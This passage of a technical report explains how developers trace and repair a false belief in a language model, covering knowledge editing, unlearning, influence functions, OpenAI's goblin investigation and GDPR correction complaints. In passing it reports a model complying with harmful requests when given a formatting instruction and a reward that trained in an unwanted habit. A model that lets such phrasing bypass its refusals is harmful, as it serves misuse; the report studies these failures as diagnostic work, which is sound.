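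These scores aren't comparable with the 2023 scores, which left out failed edits and questions the model couldn't answer before editing. JNO also edits related facts directly, so part of its lead may come from facts on its list rather than from inferences. All the other methods received the same lists, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from listed facts. The lists also contain mistakes. In a check of 200 edits from each of three datasets, about 90% of the neighbourhoods had only valid and consistent facts. Someone correcting a single belief can write the list and check every line.

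Huang and colleagues found more damage where protected facts lay close together in the model's internal space. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examined another indicator, the similarity between gradients, which Huang and colleagues cite as linked to how edits spread. A developer could use either measure to choose test questions about neighbouring facts, but these links are correlations, so a low score is no reason to skip a question.

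### How far unlearning damage reaches

RippleEdits relies on formal relations between facts. Unlearning can also harm topics that merely appear near the target in ordinary text. To measure this, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define the ripple effect as a curve:

ripple(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance x

The researchers started from questions about dangerous biology and reduced them to 584 topics, such as the anthrax attacks of 2001. For each topic, they found up to 1,000 neighbouring Wikipedia articles, measuring distance by how similar the articles' embeddings are. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote almost 353,000 multiple-choice questions.

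The distances between topics are rough. The nearest neighbour of "Agent Orange" was an album of that name, and "Blood orange" came sixth. But human workers shown one close and one distant topic identified the closer one 85 to 97% of the time, so broad comparisons between near and far topics are reasonable.

For all eight unlearning methods tested on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance from it. The recovery was smooth with a method called ELM, but TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses that persisted at every distance. The same unlearned models had shown little harm on MMLU in earlier evaluations, probably because an average over many subjects hides damage to a few.

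Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on other models with 7 to 34 billion weights, using ELM and RMU, a method that disturbs the model's hidden states on the topic to be forgotten. Each method's curve stayed nearly the same across models, and they conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method. If so, a developer could test a method on a small model first to learn what to expect on a larger one. But they repeated the test for only two of the eight methods, and tried one of those on just one additional model.

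The models also did much worse on the original questions about dangerous biology than on new questions about the same topics. Unlearning can therefore damage knowledge of distant topics while leaving most knowledge of the target topic intact, and a test that reuses the training questions would show neither problem.

For a false belief like the Sydney one, the ideal curve should show losses close to zero at every distance, because almost everything near the belief is true. With dangerous biology, by contrast, some loss nearby is welcome. Deep unlearning makes these losses harder to avoid because it deliberately weakens supporting facts as well.

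Accuracy on neighbouring topics also depends on how long unlearning runs. With RMU it fell steadily, while with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered. The developer should therefore run the related questions on several checkpoints, not only the one that best suppresses "Sydney".

### How far trained beliefs spread

SDF can also shift beliefs that the documents don't state. In a probing study, researchers trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical results that vary from place to place. They then used a truth probe to score each claim and 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true. For the dwarf planet, one of these was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

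| False claim | 3B model: claim | 3B model: related statements | 8B model: claim | 8B model: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The claim became more believable every time, but scores for related statements consistently changed to match it only in the smaller model. Scores for unrelated statements also changed in that model, but mostly stayed the same in the larger one. With 20 statements per group and two model sizes, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that there can be a trade-off between spreading a change to related statements and keeping unrelated ones unchanged.

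The model's confidence in a related statement did little to keep its score from changing. Among related statements, very low scores rose the most and high scores fell the most. Measurement noise can produce this pattern because extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle, but the unrelated statements showed no similar trend.

Training on the false claims also shrank the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements, by 0.08 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations did not shrink the gap, but training on a set of mathematical reasoning data shrank it by 0.13 in the larger model, so unfamiliar text may account for much of the effect. A developer who trains on accurate documents about Canberra should still check whether the gap shrinks.

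*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) examines how trained beliefs affect what models do. Training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted political answers less the further the questions were from the training topics, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias. SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed how the models answered questions directly related to these subjects, but not how they behaved on downstream tasks.

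That seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used implanted facts in indirect tasks such as estimating a bakery's budget, but the tasks are different. Someone who learns a new baking temperature has to use it to estimate the wear on an oven, whereas someone who learns that factory farming is harmful may or may not act differently. A belief about where a parliament is located is more like the belief about baking temperature.

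The format of the training data may also matter. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that training on questions with answers produced much stronger generalization than training on documents or articles. The developer could therefore supplement the corrective documents with some practical decisions written as questions with answers, such as how to plan a trip, and reserve other decisions for the test.

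### Who decides what should change?

All these tests need a set of correct answers. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody has specified what those answers should be. An edit changes one output, but which other answers should change with it depends on everything else that might be true.

Suppose we edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. The right response also depends on background beliefs, so two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A model that imitates many authors may not have a single set of beliefs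 to revise. When an edit fails to change related beliefs, the cause could be the editing method, or the model's beliefs may never have been coherent.

As a standard, Hase and colleagues propose the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. For a fact that depends on another, the agent calculates

P(dependent fact) = Σ P(dependent fact | version u) · P(version u)

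where the sum runs over the possible versions of the first fact. Suppose the probability that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra is 0.98 if Canberra is the capital and 0.10 if it isn't. The first figure is below 1 because some countries, such as the Netherlands, have their parliament outside the capital. If the agent gives Canberra a probability of 0.35 of being the capital, then

P(parliament in Canberra) = 0.98 · 0.35 + 0.10 · 0.65 ≈ 0.41

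When a correction raises 0.35 to 0.95, the result is about 0.94. If an edited model names the right capital but its result stays at 0.41, it has failed to infer what follows from the correction.

To test this, the team built an artificial world in which some facts make others likely, such as a person's education and occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They then edited single facts in the language model by fine-tuning a small adapter. The table shows how often the two models agreed after edits that should have changed the answer about a second fact.

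| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% |

In one case, the edit changed where a woman had studied to a university in San Salvador. Her most likely occupation should then have shifted from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change. It also failed to treat a statement and its negation coherently, both before and after the edits.

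The 1% result comes from a tiny model, which may have memorized people's occupations without learning how they depend on education. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their choice of Bayesian agent is also debatable, because they gave it the dependencies between facts in advance.

Another objection to benchmarks such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE is that most editing tests turn true answers into false ones. The paper cites earlier evidence that planting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so scores from these tests may be too optimistic for a developer who needs to correct a real error.

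### What a practical test set can do

The objection is much weaker for the Sydney belief than for an invented fact. If someone edits a model to believe that London is the capital of France, nobody can say where the French president should now live. When an edit corrects a falsehood, the developer can look up the related facts, such as where parliament, the High Court and the Reserve Bank are. It is still unclear how confident the model should be and how it should handle questions that have no settled answer.

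Before the repair, the developer can write the related questions, check each answer against a reference work, and run the questions on the unrepaired model to see which ones it already gets wrong. Park and Jo (2026) point out in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a low score on neighbouring facts may only reflect what the model didn't know before the edit, so the score means little without the earlier one. It helps to count the answers that went from wrong to right separately from those that went from right to wrong, because five repaired answers and five broken ones would cancel out in a net score.

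The number of questions limits how low a rate of damage the test can rule out. If the repair leaves all n independently chosen answers intact, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 3% of similar facts with 100 answers and about 14% with 20. Most of the test panel's controls should therefore be close to the target, where RippleBench found the largest losses.

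Practical decisions work best in pairs. One version describes the capital and the other names it:

- "I'm visiting Australia's capital in July. What should I pack?"
- "I'm visiting Canberra in July. What should I pack?"

To check whether a model still treats Sydney as Australia's capital, a tester can ask what to wear on a winter night, first in "Australia's capital" and then in "Canberra". Canberra's winter nights are close to freezing, while Sydney's are much milder. If the model recommends a warm coat only when the prompt names Canberra, it has learned the city's weather but doesn't connect "Australia's capital" with Canberra, so the repair is incomplete. If it recommends light clothes in both cases, it lacks information about Canberra's weather, and correcting the capital again won't help. The same comparison works for booking a meeting near parliament or judging whether a delegation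 that lands in Sydney at eight can reach the parliamentary chamber by nine.

The developer should leave arguable questions, such as where the prime minister lives, out of the score but still read the answers. If the answers included both residences before the repair but afterward state that no prime minister has ever lived in Sydney, the correction has gone too far.

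## A complete procedure from first report to release

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of how a developer traced an unwanted behavior to its source and repaired it. The behavior was a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly in metaphors. This is a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. OpenAI had to answer many of the questions that arise in removing a false belief, even though a model that compares a software bug to a goblin makes no false claim.

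### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked to include the word in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions rose further with GPT-5.4.

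OpenAI then looked at where the goblins appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Compared with all other responses, its rate was higher by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI next audited the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a question about fantasy novels might lead to both mentions of goblins and high scores, even if the reward didn't favor the word.

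This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. During training, goblin mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without it, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. Reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

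In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in the prompt.

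The evidence for the cause is good, but OpenAI does not report retraining the model with and without the suspect reward. The drop in March shows that the Nerdy prompt led the model to mention goblins, but it does not show that the reward had taught the model to do so. OpenAI also gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair. Outsiders could test the fine-tuning part of the explanation on a small model, since *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a dataset that produces the same habit.

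OpenAI found the faulty reward without identifying the individual answers that taught the habit, which may be much harder. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a small Qwen model a bonus during reinforcement learning for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus made the response 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers had no effect. But the attribution methods mostly detected which training steps had large gradients. Ranking steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. A developer who suspects that reinforcement learning caused the false belief should therefore audit the rewards before trying to trace it to individual answers.

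*Where do LLM values come from* describes a case closer to a false belief. In 2025, Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused its model Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

### Systems that combine tracing and repair

OpenAI's investigation needed people at every stage. *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) describes LANCET, a system meant to automate the work. LANCET starts from known bad answers, narrows down the training data with a word-based search, and scores the remaining examples with an influence function called LinFAC. LinFAC resembles EK-FAC but is faster because it handles several layers as one block.

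LANCET then trains the model on pairs of examples. One has a positive influence score I⁺, meaning that it promotes the bad answers, and the other has a negative score I⁻. Training minimizes

log σ(I⁺ · log[P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)] + I⁻ · log[P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)])

where P is an example's current probability and P₀ its probability in the original model. This makes the first example less probable and the second more probable. The expression has no lower limit, which is also the weakness of gradient ascent, so LANCET adds penalties for changing the weights and for changing predictions on examples with little influence. For the Sydney belief, a pair might consist of a false post and a page that calls Canberra the capital.

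In the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 39,819 safe examples mixed with 1,890 unsafe ones. Other models scored its answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmfulness, known prompts | Harmfulness, new prompts | Helpfulness, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mixed data | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.474 |
| Retrained without the unsafe examples | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.449 |
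| Fine-tuned on corrected answers | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.478 |
| EK-FAC search followed by unlearning | 0.685 | 0.683 | 0.472 |
| LANCET | 0.616 | 0.587 | 0.510 |

LANCET did well on both known and new prompts, while fine-tuning on corrected answers helped only with the known ones. A developer who tested only the reported question would therefore have overrated fine-tuning.

The team also found that scoring one bad answer at a time can be misleading. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, an example that promotes one bad answer can appear to suppress another. For example, a page that promotes "Melbourne" could seem to correct "Sydney". Scoring similar bad answers in groups lowered harmfulness on new prompts from 0.657 to 0.587, but raised it slightly on known prompts.

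In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) use influence scores during training to prevent toxic language, such as insults and threats. They first tried removing the most influential examples and retraining a model with 160 million weights. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

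IF-Guide scores single tokens instead. It subtracts the average gradient of harmless answers from that of toxic ones, which cancels out common words, and marks about 2% of the training tokens. The model then trains on

loss = −Σ log P(unmarked tokens) + λ Σ log P(marked tokens)

so it learns to predict the ordinary text and to avoid the marked tokens. In a model with 1 billion weights, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 59.1% to 6.5%. Filtering the data with a toxicity classifier only reduced it to 35.7%. But perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying the method to finished models through further training cost less, raising perplexity by at most 6.5%. A model with 160 million weights could do the scoring for larger ones, which cut the time for a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5.

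A false belief is harder to target than an insult, because an insult is usually offensive wherever it appears, but "Sydney" is the right word in most sentences that contain it.

Both teams used broad behaviors and many example answers, and LANCET's unsafe data were planted. Goodfire's retraining test used a behavior that had arisen by itself: OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, out of 378,000, reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. Dropping all answers written by four of the 20 models that had generated the data had the largest effect, a reduction of 84%. Checking who or what wrote the suspicious examples can therefore help.

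None of these systems covers the whole procedure, because they start after somebody has identified the bad behavior and check general quality rather than related facts. Neither LANCET nor IF-Guide compares removing its top-ranked examples with removing random ones, so a developer would have to add that test as well.

### The steps and when to go back

The full procedure has ten steps. The developer can start a repair before finishing steps 4 to 6, because editing and corrective training don't require knowing the source of the false belief. But if the developer skips those steps altogether, the next model may learn the same false belief.

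| Step | Access needed | Evidence for moving on | Sign to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Full conversation, model version, settings | The error returns in an empty conversation with search off | It needs the user's context: fix the prompt or the search source |
| 2. Temporary measure | System prompt, search or output software | Users get fewer false answers | True answers disappear too: narrow the measure |
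| 3. Test panel | The model; its weights for probes | The same false answer leads across several kinds of question | Wrong answers vary: return to intake |
| 4. Search | All training data, including post-training | Documents sorted into those that assert, deny or imply the claim | Nothing found: try other wordings and languages |
| 5. Attribution | Weights and candidate documents | Candidates score far above random documents in every wording | True pages score as high: suspect an inference |
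| 6. Causal test | Training code, checkpoints, computing power | Removal weakens the belief more than random removal, in several runs | No difference: test more documents or an earlier stage |
| 7. Choice of repair | Depends on the repair | A written aim, with limits on damage | No available repair fits: keep the temporary measure |
| 8. Checks | Original and repaired models, hidden questions | The repair meets every limit with temporary measures off | Indirect answers fail or other facts change: try another repair |
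| 9. Release | Control over deployment, logs | A small release confirms the test results | The false answer returns: restore the old version |
| 10. Future data | Data for all later models | The next model passes the panel after every stage | The belief returns: search the new data |

An outsider can carry out steps 1 and 3, except for the probes, and often step 2. With an open-weight model, an outsider can also repair and test a copy. The developer usually has to run the search and the causal test.

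Step 6 fails often enough to plan for. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments on Olmo 3 in which most filtering did no better than chance. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents that the attribution methods ranked highest did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Removing still more documents from the same ranking would have been a poor next step. Checking whether the earlier model already behaved that way takes much less work.

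### Temporary measures

The quickest measure is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." It takes minutes to add but works only in products that use that prompt. A broad instruction can also suppress good answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the Codex instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question. This ban would also cover legitimate mentions of frogs.

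SCR retrieves facts and adds them to the prompt. This can supply more detail than a fixed instruction, such as where parliament and the embassies are. But the search has to find the relevant facts even when a question depends on the capital without mentioning it, such as a question about hotels near parliament.

An output filter checks the finished answer and blocks it or has the model try again. A rule that blocks any sentence containing both "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" would also block the true sentence "Sydney is not the capital of Australia." Using another model to check the sentence avoids some of these mistakes but makes each answer slower and more expensive.

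All of these leave the belief in the weights, so the developer should turn them off when running the test panel. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, which lets anyone see what the model does on its own.

### Choosing the repair

The table matches each aim to a repair. The times are rough and assume that the developer has the necessary software.

| Aim | Access | Time | Repair |
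|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers in one product | Prompt, search or output software | Hours | Temporary measure |
| The right answer to direct questions | Weights | About a day | Weight edit, including the reversed fact |
| No answer instead of a false one | Weights and examples of the falsehood | Days | Unlearning, plus training to say "I don't know" |
| Reasoning from the true fact | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Days | Synthetic documents that rely on the fact |
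| No effect from bad post-training data | The data and training code | Days to weeks | Correct or remove the examples and repeat the stage |
| A next model without the belief | All training data | Until the next training run | Correct the data before training |

The developer should try each repair separately, on a fresh copy of the original weights. If the developer edits a copy and also trains it on corrective documents, and its answers about New Zealand get worse, nobody can tell which repair caused the damage.

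### The Sydney belief from start to finish

A user reports that the model called Sydney the capital of Australia. The support team saves the whole conversation and reproduces the error in a new one. The same day, the developer adds the instruction about Canberra to its chat app. The model then answers "Sydney" to the direct question 2 times in 100, down from 56, but in the hotel task the rate only falls from 43 to 17 in 100. Customers who write their own system prompts see no improvement.

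The test panel confirms that the model holds the false belief. A lexical search with 40 wordings returns 6,400 documents, of which 2,900 assert the falsehood and 1,700 quote it to deny it. The rest only share its words. Influence scores are used to choose 1,000 candidates for the retraining test described earlier, and the test confirms that these documents are part of the cause.

That test takes weeks, so the developer starts on a repair in the meantime, first writing down the limits the repair must meet. For each kind of question, "Sydney" may appear in at most 10 of 100 answers. Of 300 nearby facts that the model had right, it may get at most 6 wrong after the repair. When challenged, the model should abandon "Canberra" about as often as it abandons "Ottawa", which it did in 39 of 100 challenges.

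The first attempt is a weight edit because it is fast. The second uses 2,000 synthetic documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. All results are illustrative and come from tests without the prompt instruction.

| Test | Before | After the edit | After the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question: "Sydney" | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| Paraphrase: "Sydney" | 54 | 9 | 2 |
| French: "Sydney" | 47 | 21 | 4 |
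| Reversed question: "Australia" | 68 | 8 | 5 |
| Several steps: fits Sydney | 58 | 47 | 7 |
| Practical task: fits Sydney | 43 | 39 | 6 |
| Gives up "Canberra" when challenged | – | 58 | 41 |
| Nearby facts that went wrong, of 300 | – | 21 | 4 |

The edit almost eliminates the false answer to the direct question, but the model still puts the capital on the coast and books hotels in Sydney. It also gets 21 of the 300 nearby facts wrong. When the developer runs the control edit about Ottawa on another copy, that copy gets 17 wrong. Most of the damage therefore comes from the editing method, and further edits for French or parliament would probably add to it. The developer discards the edited model and returns to step 7.

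The copy trained on documents meets every limit. Four of the 300 nearby facts went wrong, compared with three in a copy trained only on ordinary text, so the documents themselves seem to have done little harm. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the developer notes this in the release record.

The developer first releases the repaired model to 5% of the app's users, without the instruction about Canberra. Of 2,000 logged answers that name a capital for Australia, 11 name Sydney. The developer reads those 11 conversations, finds that the user had insisted on Sydney in nine of them, releases the model to everyone, and keeps the old weights in case a problem appears later.

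### Keeping the belief out of later models

The next model may train on the same web pages and, as in the goblin case, on text written by the unrepaired model. Suppose the next fine-tuning set contains 300,000 answers that the Sydney model wrote before the repair, and a search finds 120 that place the capital or parliament in Sydney. The developer should correct these 120 answers and the 1,000 documents from the retraining test. Deleting them, as Ai2 did with mentions of a cutoff date, would remove the false claim without adding the correct one.

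The GPT-5.5 case showed that models already in training need attention too. Once the cause is known, the developer should list every training run that uses the affected data and decide whether to stop it, change the data for its remaining stages, or plan to repair the model afterwards.

You may also be able to screen data before training. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a way to predict which behaviors a set of better and worse answers will strengthen or weaken. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what a model then learned. Because the method predicts behaviors, it might catch a reward for mentioning goblins more easily than 120 examples that give the wrong location for a parliament. For a single fact, running the panel after every training stage is a more direct check.

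### Who can demand a correction

European data protection law gives nobody the right to make a developer correct the Sydney belief, because it covers only information about people. If a false statement is about a person, Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. Article 5(1)(d) also requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate.

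The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's account in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was not possible. OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. In noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, the group asked the Austrian authority to investigate, enforce the man's request for access to his data, and impose a fine.

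The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending at the end of that year.

The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports the second, more serious complaint. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, received a ChatGPT response claiming he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Norwegian authority under the accuracy rule in Article 5. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. The Irish commission has since taken the lead in this case too. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

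The Holmen case also shows why intake should include the full chat history. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes failed attempts to get the false story from ChatGPT and four other chatbots. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory was off and that the answer could be reproduced in other accounts, but it had not shared evidence of this. Without the full chat history, outsiders cannot rule out that earlier messages influenced the answer. ChatGPT no longer produces the story, but noyb attributes this to web search, so the error may still be in the weights.

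Whether every such invention counts as personal data is unsettled. Jansen and Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's story named Holmen in full and included details that resembled his real life, so it could easily pass for fact.

Even a willing developer may be unable to find everything about a person in its training data. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI for access to their data, not for a correction. OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person, and that searching for an exact identifier, such as an email address, would not find every mention. It found no match for the address and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. Such a filter might not be enough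 for Holmen, because a model can invent a crime that no document in its training data mentions.
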